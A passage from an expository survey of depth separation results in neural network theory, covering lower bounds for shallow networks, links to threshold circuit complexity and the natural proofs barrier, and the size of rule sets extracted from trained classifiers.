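This lower bound depends on a strict sense of "approximate", in which Lin and colleagues require the network's power series to match the product in every term up to degree n. Such a network can reach any accuracy over a wider range by scaling its inputs down and its output up. Shrinking the inputs by a factor of 10 shrinks the product by a factor of 10^n and the unwanted terms by at least 10^(n+1), so the relative error falls. But the output weights must grow by a factor of 10^n, which is 10^32 for 32 numbers, while each multiplication in the tree needs a factor of only 100.

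Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The Power of Deeper Networks for Expressing Natural Functions*, replaced the condition on power series with a more familiar one. They asked how many neurons a network needs to make its largest error over a given range as small as desired by adjusting only its weights. With one hidden layer, the answer is again exactly 2^n. This still gives no bound for a fixed tolerance such as 1%, which a smaller network might meet. The result also excludes ReLU neurons, because they produce straight pieces and need more and more of them to follow a curved function as the tolerance shrinks.

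The 2^n bound applies only when the inputs can vary continuously. If every input is 0 or 1, the product is an AND, which one neuron can compute. If every input is +1 or −1, the product depends only on whether the number of −1s is odd, so it is parity again and needs only a small hidden layer.

Exponential growth in the number of neurons also requires many different variables. Rolnick and Tegmark show that x^1000, which has only one variable, takes 1,001 neurons in one hidden layer and at most 70 in a deep network. The deep network is much smaller, but the one-layer network does not need exponentially many neurons. For a polynomial that is a sum of c products, one hidden layer needs at least 1/c of the neurons required by the product that needs the most, so the number is still exponential as long as the polynomial has few terms.

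### What a second hidden layer saves

With more than one hidden layer, a network can multiply its inputs in groups and then multiply the results. For 32 numbers and two hidden layers, the first layer can handle eight groups of four with 8 × 16 = 128 neurons, and the second can multiply the eight results with 256. The total is 384. In general, Rolnick and Tegmark show that k hidden layers need at most about n^((k−1)/k)·2^(n^(1/k)) neurons. The sawtooth divides up in the same way, since one hidden layer can do the work of several tent maps. These numbers of neurons are enough:

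| Hidden layers | Sawtooth with 20 tent maps | Product of 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 384 |
| 3 | 320 | 144 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | 80 | 124 |

Nearly all of the reduction in neurons comes from adding the second hidden layer. Flattening the product network from five hidden layers to two roughly triples the number of neurons, while flattening it to one multiplies it by 35 million. For the sawtooth, counting pieces shows that the figures in the table are close to the minimum. For the product, Rolnick and Tegmark only conjecture that the exponent must grow as n^(1/k) with k hidden layers.

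They also trained networks of various widths and depths to multiply 20 numbers drawn at random between 0 and 2. With both ReLU and smooth neurons, the width needed for a good result fell rapidly as they added layers, much as the formula predicts. This is weaker evidence than a proof, because training may fail to find weights that would work. Also, the average product is 1 but half of the products are below about 0.003, so a few large ones account for most of the error.

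Logarithms provide another way to test the theorem. A product of positive numbers is the exponential of the sum of their logarithms. A network can compute the logarithms in its first hidden layer and the exponential in its second, and both are functions of one variable. *Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) includes a lemma for approximating such functions. If the slope is at most L on an interval of length 2R, then 2RL/ε ReLU neurons are enough for an error of at most ε.

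For 32 inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 and an error of at most 0.01, this comes to about a million neurons, far more than the 384 smooth neurons in the table. But the number grows only as the square of n if the products stay the same size. Using logarithms thus avoids exponential growth with two hidden layers, at least for positive inputs and a fixed tolerance. The conjecture could still be true, because it is about networks of a fixed size whose error can shrink to zero. The product theorem, however, is about networks with one hidden layer, so a list of rules with one intermediate stage may avoid the exponential growth.

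### Why one hidden layer cannot measure distance cheaply

*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) proves an exponential separation between networks with one hidden layer and networks with two, and avoids several of these weaknesses. The result holds for a fixed error, for almost any activation function (including ReLU) and for weights of any size. The target function is close to a radial function, which depends only on the input's distance from the origin.

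Two hidden layers suit radial functions well. As *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the network can first compute the squared distance and then apply a function of one variable to it. The first hidden layer squares each coordinate with its own group of neurons, and the second applies the one-variable function to the sum of the squares. A network with one hidden layer has no earlier layer in which to compute that sum.

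Eldan and Shamir turned this intuition into a proof with the Fourier transform, which expresses a function as a combination of waves. We can plot each wave as a point whose direction from the origin is the wave's direction of travel and whose distance from the origin is its frequency. A single neuron computes σ(w·x + b), which changes only as x moves along w, so it contains only waves that travel along w, and its plot lies on one line through the origin. The plot of a network with k neurons in one hidden layer therefore lies on at most k lines. A radial function is the same in every direction, so its plot spreads equally over all directions.

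Eldan and Shamir measure the error as an average over inputs drawn from a particular probability distribution. In the Fourier plot, this weighting blurs each line into a tube of fixed radius. The Fourier transform preserves total squared error, so the network cannot reproduce any part of the target that lies outside its tubes.

The rest of the argument depends on the number of dimensions, d. A dozen tubes can cover much of a large circle in a plane, but in d dimensions, k tubes cover at most a fraction of about k·e^(−d) of a large sphere. Ignoring the constants in the theorem, a network with 100 inputs would need around 10^43 neurons to cover a substantial part of the sphere.

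The tubes overlap near the origin, so the target must have much of its Fourier content far from the origin, at high frequencies. Eldan and Shamir built the target from about d² thin spherical shells, with the value +1 on some and −1 on others. A thin shell contains high frequencies, but contributions from different shells might cancel. Eldan and Shamir therefore considered random signs and proved that at least one choice of signs keeps enough of the high frequencies, though the proof does not identify which. Finally, they smoothed the edges of the shells so that a network with continuous neurons can compute the function.

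The resulting theorem shows that a network with two hidden layers can compute the function with a width of order d^(19/4), while a network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width is exponential in d. The polynomial width is still large. For d = 100 inputs, it is about 3 billion, ignoring constant factors.

Few people are likely to want a function with alternating shells, but the theorem also implies that simpler functions are hard for narrow networks with one hidden layer. One example is testing whether a point lies inside a given ball, which a bank might do to flag applications that are unusually far from the average. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) uses the fact that a shell is a large ball with a smaller ball removed. If a narrow network with one hidden layer could perform this test accurately,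 we could put copies for balls of different sizes side by side, add them with suitable signs, and obtain Eldan and Shamir's function, still with one hidden layer. That would contradict their theorem. Because errors add up over all the shells, the argument excludes only networks whose squared error is below a small constant divided by d⁴.

### A shorter proof with a limit on weights

Daniely's separation has a much shorter proof and an explicit target. The input consists of two points x and x′ on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the function is

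F(x, x′) = sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩),

where ⟨x, x′⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Two hidden layers can compute the inner product first and the sine second, with a width of at most 16πd⁵/ε for an error of ε. With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and weights no larger than 2^d, a network needs 2^(Ω(d log d)) neurons to get within a certain fixed error, which means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to d log d.

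Daniely splits functions of the inner product into components according to their degree as polynomials. The sine wave oscillates so often that no polynomial of degree below d² approximates it well, so much of the wave lies in components of higher degree. A single neuron depends on x only through its projection onto one direction, and on x′ only through its projection onto another. At high degree there are so many independent patterns that one such neuron can correlate only very weakly with the target. Bounded weights limit how much the output can amplify that correlation, so the network needs a vast number of neurons. The argument for the inner product modulo 2 in threshold circuits has the same structure.

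If we ignore the requirement that d be large enough, Daniely's formula gives a lower bound of only about three neurons for a network with one hidden layer when d = 20, because allowing weights up to 2^d removes nearly all of the advantage. For d = 100, the lower bound is more than 10^55 neurons, while the network with two hidden layers needs a width of at most about 5 × 10^11 divided by the permitted error. That upper limit comes from a general-purpose lemma, so a better design might use fewer neurons.

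The results of Daniely and of Eldan and Shamir have complementary limitations. Daniely's inputs are uniform on two spheres, a natural and bounded set, but the result holds only for weights of limited size. Eldan and Shamir allow weights of any size, but their input distribution covers all of space, with a fair amount of its probability far from the centre.

### The same separation for a gently varying function

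In both results, the target also becomes steeper as the number of inputs grows, so it is unclear whether the number of inputs is what makes one hidden layer fail. Rescaling can convert steepness, the required accuracy and the size of the region into one another. For example, dividing a steep function by 1,000 makes it gentle, but an error of 0.1 in the original becomes an error of 0.0001.

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, put the known results on a common scale, where the target's slope has a fixed limit and most inputs lie inside a ball of radius 1. On this scale, Eldan and Shamir's theorem excludes small networks only at an accuracy of about d^(−5), and Daniely's only at about d^(−3), where d is the number of input variables. For 100 variables, ignoring constants, these are errors of one part in 10 billion and one in a million. Neither theorem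 therefore rules out a small flat version of a judgment that is accurate to 1%.

This gap is unavoidable for radial functions. Safran and colleagues cite earlier work proving that one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every radial function if the slope, accuracy and radius all stay fixed. A separation at constant accuracy therefore needed a different target function.

Safran and colleagues built one from the inner product modulo 2, which outputs 1 when two bit strings both have a one in an odd number of positions. When the bits are scaled to fit inside a unit ball, inputs that differ in one bit end up very close together and may have opposite answers, so the function would have to change steeply between them. To avoid this, they gave each pair of strings a label, a point in the ball at least 0.4 away from the label of every other pair. For strings of length d, the input has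 4d numbers, and the first 2d are the label. The function ignores the label, rounds the other numbers to bits and computes the inner product modulo 2. Because the labels keep inputs with opposite answers at least a fixed distance apart, the function can vary gently between them.

With two hidden layers, a ReLU network of width 2d computes this function exactly on the relevant inputs. It follows the same plan as the three-level threshold circuit for the inner product modulo 2, and for strings of 100 bits it has 301 neurons. With one hidden layer, the mean squared error stays above 1/400 unless the width or the weights are exponential in d. For comparison, always answering 1/2 gives a mean squared error of 1/4. Safran and colleagues note that their method can raise the lower bound from 1/400 to almost 1/16.

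Their proof converts a good approximate network into an exact threshold circuit. They first show that a narrow network that works on the real-valued inputs would yield one that computes the inner product modulo 2 correctly for most strings of bits. They then need a network that is right for every string. For this, they disguise an input at random without changing its answer, using the identity

IP(x, y) = IP(x+x′, y+y′) + IP(x′, y′) + IP(x+x′, y′) + IP(x′, y+y′) (mod 2),

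where IP is the inner product and x′ and y′ are random strings. They also add random pairs of bits that leave the answer unchanged, and shuffle the positions. Even an unusual string then looks nearly random to the network. Averaging the network's outputs over many disguises gives the right answer for every string, and all the copies fit side by side in the same hidden layer.

Finally, they replace each neuron with a modest number of threshold gates. This gives a two-level threshold circuit that computes the inner product modulo 2 exactly, and Hajnal and co-authors proved in 1987 that any such circuit with small weights needs exponentially many gates.

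This repaired the weakness in the earlier separations, because the slope, the accuracy and the radius all stay fixed while d grows. The exponential growth in the flat network's size therefore comes from the number of inputs, and accepting a slightly less accurate flat version does not avoid it. The limit on weights remains, and nobody has proved a separation of this kind for bounded inputs and unlimited weights. The limit may not matter much in practice, since Safran and colleagues point out that stable training by gradient descent would take exponentially many steps to reach exponentially large weights.

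The choice of inputs matters more. The theorem's inputs cluster around exponentially many separate points, each with its own label, and the underlying function is still defined on bits. Safran and colleagues also cite a result by Hsu and co-authors for inputs spread evenly over the unit cube: for any fixed average error, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate every function whose slope stays below a fixed limit. Flattening such a function to that accuracy can therefore require exponential width only if its inputs are far from evenly spread.

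## How far the depth hierarchy is proved and what blocks further proof

For circuits of AND and OR gates, Håstad's theorem shows that every extra level can save exponentially many gates. For a decade, there was no comparable theorem for neural networks. The theorems about radial functions compared one hidden layer with two, and the sawtooth theorem compared a fixed number of layers with a number that grows with the problem. Nobody could prove that some function needs exponentially many neurons with two hidden layers but only a modest number with 20. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, August 2026) separated every depth from the next, but only for inputs very unlike ordinary data.

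The older functions, which depend on only one input or only on the distance from the origin, could not have closed the gap. Vardi and Shamir proved that, under suitable input distributions, if a network of fixed depth and polynomial width can approximate such a function, then so can a network with two hidden layers of polynomial width. With one input, the deeper network produces only polynomially many straight pieces, so one hidden layer of polynomial width can reproduce them all. A function of distance needs one more layer to approximate the squared distance.

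### Why a proof would settle old questions about threshold circuits

A depth separation between neural networks usually implies one between threshold circuits, where progress stopped long ago. Theorists can separate threshold circuits of depth two from those of depth three only if they limit the weights, and they cannot separate depth three from any larger fixed depth.

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) uses the fact that, when inputs are bits, two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate with whole-number weights. If z is the gate's weighted sum minus its threshold, then ReLU(z+1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z is at least 0, and 0 when z is at most −1. Every threshold circuit that computes a yes-or-no function of bits therefore has a ReLU version of similar size and at most twice the depth. A proof that no small ReLU network of a given depth can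 compute such a function also proves that no small threshold circuit of half that depth can compute it.

A function of real numbers might escape this. The sawtooth does, since nobody has proved the corresponding result that threshold circuits of polynomial depth can do more than those of fixed depth. But Vardi and Shamir showed in 2020 that well-behaved functions do not escape. For d inputs, their theorem has three main conditions:

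- The function's values stay within a range that is polynomial in d, apart from rare exceptions.
- Nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin.
- Once we know all the coordinates except one, the last is rarely concentrated in an extremely narrow range. Bell-shaped distributions that are not too narrow satisfy this, as does the uniform distribution on a ball.

Suppose that ReLU networks of polynomial width can approximate such a function at some fixed depth k′ but not at a smaller depth k, where k is at least 4. Then some other function has a polynomial-size threshold circuit at depth 3k′+1 but no polynomial-size one at depth k−2. For example, separating ReLU depth 5 from depth 4 would separate 16 levels of threshold gates from two, with weights of any size. A ReLU separation with k = 5 would give the first separation of three levels from any larger fixed number. In each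 case, it is enough for the width needed at depth k to grow faster than any polynomial, even if the growth is not exponential.

To prove this, Vardi and Shamir rebuild the deep network to calculate with bits. The new network rounds each input to a point on a grid and writes it in binary. A threshold circuit then does the original network's multiplications and additions in binary, and a final layer converts the result back to a real number. If the threshold circuit had an equivalent with only k−2 levels, replacing it with that equivalent would give a ReLU network of depth k for the same function, which by assumption does not exist.

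Rounding the inputs rarely changes the output much, even though the original network may be so steep in places that a tiny change in an input alters the output completely. The output is bounded, so any very steep stretch must be short. Along any one coordinate, the network has only polynomially many straight pieces, so a random input rarely falls near a steep one.

The same construction shows that large weights can add little in this setting. Any polynomial-width network of depth k, whatever the size of its weights, has an equivalent of depth 3k+3 with polynomial width and weights at most polynomial in d.

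### The natural proofs obstacle

If the shallower network has depth 6 or more, a separation would imply a lower bound for threshold circuits with at least four levels. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in the 1990s why the usual methods are unlikely to prove such a bound.

The proof that parity is hard for AND/OR circuits shows that, for any small circuit of fixed depth, we can fix most of the input bits in a way that makes the output constant. Fixing most of the bits never makes parity constant, and the same is true of almost all functions. The proof therefore contains a general test for hard functions, since any function that can't be made constant this way is hard for these circuits. Razborov and Rudich call a proof natural if its test has three properties.

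1. It is useful: no function with a small circuit of the given type passes.
2. It is large: a noticeable share of all functions pass.
3. It is constructive: given the full table of a function's 2^n values, a computer can run the test in time polynomial in the length of the table.

Cryptographers want small circuits that compute pseudorandom functions. Each such function depends on a secret key, and without the key no efficient test can tell its table of values from a random one. If a type of circuit can compute these functions, a natural proof against that type would provide an efficient test that all the pseudorandom tables fail and a noticeable share of random tables pass. This test would break the cryptography, so if the cryptography is secure, no natural proof exists against that type of circuit.

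*Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* (2012) calls natural proofs "self-defeating" because, in proving one lower bound, they provide an algorithm that refutes a stronger one that most people believe, namely that breaking pseudorandom functions is hard.

AND/OR circuits of fixed depth are too weak to compute pseudorandom functions. Xu notes that a test can distinguish the functions they compute from random ones in far less than 2^n time. Threshold circuits are probably strong enough. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, and separately Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks, found candidate pseudorandom functions that need only four levels of threshold gates. According to *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017), the security of Naor and Reingold's candidates rests on the difficulty of problems such as factoring. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching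 Lemma cannot prove* (2026) points out that even for AND/OR circuits, natural proofs cannot give stronger lower bounds if circuits of logarithmic depth can compute sufficiently secure pseudorandom functions.

This excludes one style of proof, which covers most of the known proofs, but it does not make a lower bound impossible. *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* observes that strong enough lower bounds give a useful and constructive test anyway, so the property to avoid is largeness. Xu describes a method by Ryan Williams that avoids largeness by analysing whether circuits can ever output 1 instead of working with tables of values.

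### A separation at every depth

Safran's theorem holds for every k and d of at least 2. For each pair, there is a function of d inputs with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1, and a ReLU network of depth k+1 computes it exactly with a width of at most a constant times d⁴. But every ReLU network of depth k and width up to

2^d / (2d(k−1))

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 under a particular distribution of inputs, whatever its weights. Always answering 1/2 gives a mean squared error of 1/12, so the shallower network can remove at most half of that.

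For 100 inputs and k = 3, the constants in the proof give the deeper network a width of about 1.1 billion, while the shallower one must be wider than 3 × 10^27. For 30 inputs or fewer, the same constants give no saving, because the deeper network is wider than the shallow networks that the theorem rules out.

The proof starts with the tent function 1 − |x₁| on a cube where each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1. A network with no hidden layer can only compute a linear function plus a constant, so its mean squared error on the tent function is at least 1/12.

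Safran then shrinks the cube and places a copy near each of the 2^d corners of a larger cube, with a miniature of the function inside each copy. A deeper network needs only one extra hidden layer to handle all the copies. That layer computes where a point lies within its small cube and discards which cube it is in. The rest of the network then computes the original function.

A shallower network does not have an extra layer for this. Each neuron in its first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat cut through the space, and Safran arranges the small cubes so that no cut passes through more than d of them. With 20 inputs, there are 1,048,576 small cubes, and 1,000 neurons can cut at most 20,000 of them, or about 2%. Inside an uncut cube, each first-layer neuron is either always on or always off, so the layer is linear there and we can merge it into the next one. On that cube, the network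 is equivalent to one with one fewer layer, but it still has to compute the previous function.

Repeating the construction k−1 times gives the full target. In each round, a network of width w leaves at least a fraction 1 − wd/2^d of the cubes uncut, so its error is at least

(1/12)(1 − wd/2^d)^(k−1).

At the width in the theorem, the rounds together reduce this by at most half, leaving at least 1/24. As in the proofs for AND/OR circuits, the argument restricts the inputs to a region where a layer is redundant, then removes that layer.

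Arranging the small cubes takes the most effort. Half the corners of an ordinary cube lie on a single face, so one cut could pass through half a million of them when d is 20. Safran shifts each corner slightly so that no cut contains more than d of them. The network has to be able to undo these shifts, so he builds them from parities. The shift at each corner is a weighted sum of about d³ parities, each over a random set of coordinate signs, and one hidden layer can compute them all with about d⁴ neurons. The shifted corners only narrowly avoid lining up, so Safran has to make each small cube at least about 2^(d³) times smaller than the original to stop a cut from passing through more than d of them.

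### Scale, smoothness and precision

Shrinking the copies so much makes the function extremely steep. To bring the slope back to 1, Safran stretches the whole input space, which moves every input to a distance of at least 2^(c(k−1)d³) from the origin, for some constant c. With ten inputs and k = 3, that distance is more than 10^600, while the largest number the standard 64-bit floating-point format can represent is about 10^308.

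The barrier does not apply to the theorem because of this distance. Vardi and Shamir require nearly all inputs to lie within a polynomial distance, and they use this in their proof when writing the rounded inputs in binary. That step needs more neurons as the number of grid points grows, and here that number would be exponential. So, as far as anyone knows, Safran's theorem has no consequences for threshold circuits.

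We could instead squeeze the inputs into a unit cube and accept an exponentially steep function, but the answer would then depend on digits that nobody could measure. With ten inputs and k = 3, rounding the inputs to 100 decimal places would preserve which large-scale corner each input is near but erase everything that affects the answer. The theorem shows that no general rule lets us remove a layer without greatly enlarging the network, but a judgment based on real measurements cannot depend on its inputs in this way.

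Krishnan and Mossel proved in June 2026 that if a ReLU network of depth k and width w exactly computes a certain product of n real numbers, each chosen by one input bit, then w^k must be at least proportional to 2^n. This bound also depends on exact computation, because a threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute the product to any polynomial number of digits.

Smoothness matters even for networks with one hidden layer. Safran and colleagues proved in 2019 that a width of exp(O(ε^(−9) log(d/ε))) is enough to approximate gently varying radial functions to error ε, which is polynomial in d when ε is fixed. For an error of 0.1, the exponent of d is around a billion, so a polynomial bound can still be useless in practice. They also proved that the width cannot be polynomial in both d and 1/ε, even for the cone max(0, 1 − ‖x‖). Under a suitable distribution of inputs, reducing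 the error to about d^(−6) takes exponential width.

### An exact separation at an ordinary scale

Safran also proved a separation that avoids extreme distances and slopes but requires the network to compute the function exactly. The function takes values between 0 and 1 on the cube [−1, 1]^d, where d is the number of inputs, and its slope is at most 2√d. A depth-4 network of polynomial width computes it. Any depth-3 network that matches it everywhere inside the cube needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in its first hidden layer, which is more than 6 × 10^27 for 100 inputs.

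Safran compares scales by multiplying the radius of the input region by the slope and dividing by the range of the output, which gives a number that rescaling cannot change. With 100 inputs, this number is at most 200 for the exact separation, but it has more than 600,000 digits for the general theorem at k = 3.

The function starts as a pyramid, max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|). At 2^(d−1) points on the edge of its base, the creases meet in a way that no network with one hidden layer can reproduce, even very close to the point. A depth-3 network must therefore have a first-layer cut through each of these points. Otherwise, the first layer would be linear near the point and could be merged into the second, leaving only one hidden layer, which cannot reproduce the creases. Safran again shifts the points so that no cut passes through more than d of them, which gives the bound.

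But the shifts change the pyramid's height by at most 1/(32(d−1)) at any point, and a depth-3 network can compute the original pyramid with 2d+1 neurons. For 100 inputs, a depth-3 network with 201 neurons is therefore within 0.0004 of Safran's function everywhere. Someone who wanted a simpler version of a learned judgment would surely accept that error, so the exponential size matters only if the copy must be exact.

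### What remains open, and why theorists still expect a cost

For bounded inputs, moderate slopes and realistic accuracy, the known exponential lower bounds apply only to networks with one hidden layer. Every useful 20-layer network might therefore have a modestly larger version with three or four layers, since no theorem rules this out. Safran suggests that the next step is to separate depth 4 from depth 3 under Vardi and Shamir's conditions. Vardi and Shamir's barrier applies only when the shallower network has depth 4 or more, so this separation is not known to require solving a major open problem about circuits first.

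The lack of a theorem is weak evidence that circuits can be flattened without growing much. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, natural proofs would fail against threshold circuits with four or more levels, even if flattening those circuits always made them exponentially larger. We should therefore expect to lack these proofs whether or not flattening makes circuits much larger.

Complexity theory also gives a reason to expect that flattening sometimes requires many more neurons. Suppose that every network had an equivalent with some fixed number of layers and only polynomially more neurons. Any computation on bits that takes a polynomial number of steps has a circuit of polynomial size, which we can turn into a ReLU network and flatten. Vardi and Shamir note that, by a result of Wolfgang Maass, the flattened network would have an equivalent threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial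 size. Every such computation would then need only a fixed number of parallel rounds, including evaluating an arbitrary circuit from a description of its gates. Decades of research on parallel algorithms have produced nothing close to this, and most complexity theorists believe it is impossible. If they are right, flattening to a fixed depth sometimes requires more than a polynomial increase in neurons, though not necessarily an exponential one.

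That argument is about depth that grows with the input, whereas 20 layers is a fixed depth. The case that flattening from one fixed depth to another can require more than polynomial growth in size relies more on the analogy with AND/OR circuits, where theorists have proved that each added level lets polynomial-size circuits compute more functions. It also helps to consider the alternative. If every four-level threshold circuit could be rewritten with three levels and only polynomial growth in size, we could apply this to the lowest four levels of any deeper circuit and repeat until only three levels remained. Three levels would then be enough for everything that any fixed number of levels can do at polynomial size.

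Few theorists expect this, but shallow threshold circuits can do more than intuition suggests. They can add a long list of numbers in two levels and multiply two numbers in three. If the cryptographic candidates are secure, four levels are enough to compute functions that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

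## What flat rules cost when they are read off a trained network

The theorems so far mostly compare networks with networks, or circuits with circuits. Rewriting a trained classifier as rules about its inputs also changes the kind of gate, because a rule is usually an AND of facts about the input, while a neuron takes a weighted vote. This change can make the set of rules enormously larger than the classifier, even when the classifier is a single neuron with no hidden layers to remove.

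Suppose a bank describes each loan applicant by 31 yes-or-no facts and approves anyone with at least 16 facts in their favour. One threshold neuron can do this by giving every fact a weight of 1. An OR of ANDs needs C(31,16) = 300,540,195 rules, one for each set of 16 facts. An applicant with exactly 16 favourable facts must satisfy at least one rule. If that rule left out any of the 16, an otherwise identical applicant with only 15 would satisfy it too. The rule must therefore include all 16, so no applicant with a different set of exactly 16 can satisfy it. Reading the whole list at one rule a second, eight hours a day, would take more than 28 years.

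Computing the parity of 32 bits takes about seven times as many rules, but few people want a classifier to do that, whereas adding up the points in someone's favour is a common way to make a decision.

The extra length disappears if a rule is allowed to count. "At least 16 of these 31" fits on one line, and researchers who extract rules from networks have used such m-of-n rules since the 1990s. Alexander and Mozer matched each neuron's weights against templates for these rules, which they thought people would find easy to understand. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, describe a neuron with weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8. Any two inputs reach the threshold, and their method finds the rule "at least two of the five". An older method, which writes everything as an OR of ANDs, lists all ten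 pairs.

The method does not always find the short rule. Liu and colleagues also describe a neuron with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29. Any three of the first six inputs add up to at least 30, and any two of them with the seventh add up to at most 24. The seventh input therefore never matters, and the neuron computes "at least three of the first six". The method misses this rule because it tests for a vote among all seven inputs, and it instead produces a nested formula in which inputs appear 34 times. When a neuron matches none of its templates, the method splits the problem on one input at a time, and in the worst case the formula is exponentially long.

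### Trees and diagrams

A decision tree tests one input at a time, and each result determines the next test. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes Trepan, a program that queries a trained network to build a tree that approximates it.

An exact decision tree for the bank's rule is no smaller than the list. Each leaf that approves an applicant corresponds to an AND of the answers on the path to it, so the tree needs at least as many approving leaves as the list has rules. The same argument requires at least as many refusing leaves, so the tree needs at least 601,080,390 leaves in total. A tree that checks the facts in order and stops once it finds 16 on one side has exactly this many.

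A decision diagram is like a tree except that branches can merge. In the bank's case, two branches can merge if they match in both the number of favourable facts and the number of unfavourable facts so far, because nothing else about the earlier answers matters. The decision is still open at 16 × 16 combinations of these counts, so 256 nodes are enough.

| Form of the bank's rule | Size |
|---|---|
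| Threshold neuron | 1 neuron |
| Rule that can count | 1 rule |
| OR of ANDs | 300,540,195 rules |
| Decision tree | 601,080,390 leaves |
| Decision diagram | 256 nodes |

The diagram is small because each node stands for an intermediate result, the two counts so far, so it is not a flat list.

Decision trees can also test a weighted sum of the inputs at each node, as Telgarsky allows in his theorem about sums of trees, and such a tree can apply the bank's rule with one test. Even so, a network with 60 layers and 90 neurons can compute a sawtooth for which any sum of these trees with up to 134,217,728 nodes in total has an average error of at least 1/64. The same case of the theorem rules out ReLU networks with at most three layers only if they have at most eight neurons.

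The bound for trees is much stronger because trees never feed one result into another, so the number of pieces grows by addition rather than multiplication. Flat rules can therefore be long for two different reasons. The first is that ANDs of single facts are bad at counting, and letting rules count would fix this. The second is that trees with weighted questions can count but lack the repeated composition that makes deep networks compact.

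### Rewriting small networks exactly

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi, 2020) converts whole trained networks into decision diagrams without any loss of accuracy. The networks take bits as inputs and their neurons are threshold gates, so each neuron computes a function of bits, which the method turns into a decision diagram. It connects these diagrams in the same way as the neurons and combines them, starting from the inputs, into a single sentential decision diagram. In this more general kind of diagram, a node can branch on a condition about several inputs at once. The structure makes some otherwise intractable questions easy. For example, a computer can count, in time proportional to the diagram's size, how many possible inputs the network accepts.

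They tested the method on networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in 16 × 16 black-and-white images. The first layer produces a 7 × 7 grid of outputs, the second reduces it to 3 × 3, and a single neuron then classifies the image. A network that distinguishes 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy became a diagram with 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. Two networks for distinguishing 1 from 2, which differed only in their random starting weights, became diagrams with 1,298 and 203 nodes. A lookup table would need an entry for each of the 2^256 possible images, so the diagrams are tiny by comparison.

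Having the whole function in this form let Shi and colleagues measure robustness over all possible images, which they could not have done with a test set. The two networks for 1 and 2 have similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, but reversing the first network's answer takes 11.77 pixel changes on average, while reversing the second's takes only 3.62.

These results show that an exact rewriting of a trained network can be small, at least when it is allowed to be a diagram. But the networks were small too, and none of their neurons had more than nine inputs. Even a single neuron that takes all 256 pixels as input is much harder to rewrite exactly.

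A diagram for one neuron has to keep track of the weighted total so far. If the weights are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the weights and threshold add up to W, each step has only about W totals to distinguish, so a diagram for n inputs needs at most about nW nodes. If the weights can be any real numbers, every combination of the first i inputs might give a different total, which would take 2^i nodes. But the remaining n−i inputs can contribute only 2^(n−i) different amounts, and totals that fall between the same two critical values can share a node, so about 2^(n−i) nodes are always enough. The smaller of these two limits is highest halfway through, at 2^(n/2). For 256 pixels, this upper bound is 2^128 nodes per step.

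Shi and colleagues therefore rounded the weights. With two digits of precision, a single neuron distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.6% accuracy, and with one digit, about 97.8%. Each additional digit multiplied the size of the diagram, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Most of an exact diagram's size thus came from digits with almost no effect on accuracy. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) notes more generally that earlier compilers of this kind can handle only small networks.

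### Extracting rules from larger networks

Complexity theory also suggests that no fast method works for every network. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, reports a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. Most theorists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Golea also found that learning rules directly from the data is often NP-hard, so the difficulty is not specific to neural networks.

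Hidden layers make flat rules longer because the extraction method has to replace each neuron's name with that neuron's own rules. Suppose three neurons each take a majority vote of 31 inputs, with no inputs in common, and the output is 1 when at least two of the neurons output 1. Each flat rule must list 16 favourable inputs for each of two neurons, which gives 3 × 300,540,195² rules, or about 2.7 × 10^17. Four lines are enough if rules may name neurons and count. Thrun observes that most extraction methods do give each neuron its own rule.

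Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler, in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that a simple extraction method usually produces many redundant rules, which can be as hard to understand as the network itself. A better method can remove redundant rules, but none of the 300 million rules for the bank's neuron are redundant. Liu and colleagues say that large formulas are "inevitable" for an exact method when the neurons have no convenient form.

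If a network has learned a function like those in the depth separation theorems, a complete and exact list of flat reasons for its judgments must be exponentially long. However, the theorems do not show that training finds such functions. The result also applies only to a list covering every judgment the network might make, since the reason for one particular judgment can be much shorter.

The usual way to shorten the list is to give up exactness. Liu and colleagues propose rules that give probabilities, such as how likely the output is to be 1 when a certain input is 1. For the bank's neuron, 31 such rules could cover the facts, one rule for each. But if each of the other facts is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, one favourable fact raises the probability of approval only from 50% to about 57%. The rules are short and true, but they don't explain why the bank approved any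 particular applicant. Computing such probabilities can also be hard, because even deciding whether the output is ever 1 is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer.

More commonly, researchers extract ordinary rules that agree with the network most of the time. They measure both fidelity, the share of test cases in which the rules agree with the network, and accuracy, the share in which the rules are right. Zhou pointed out that these aims conflict whenever the network makes a mistake, because the rules can be right only by disagreeing with the network.

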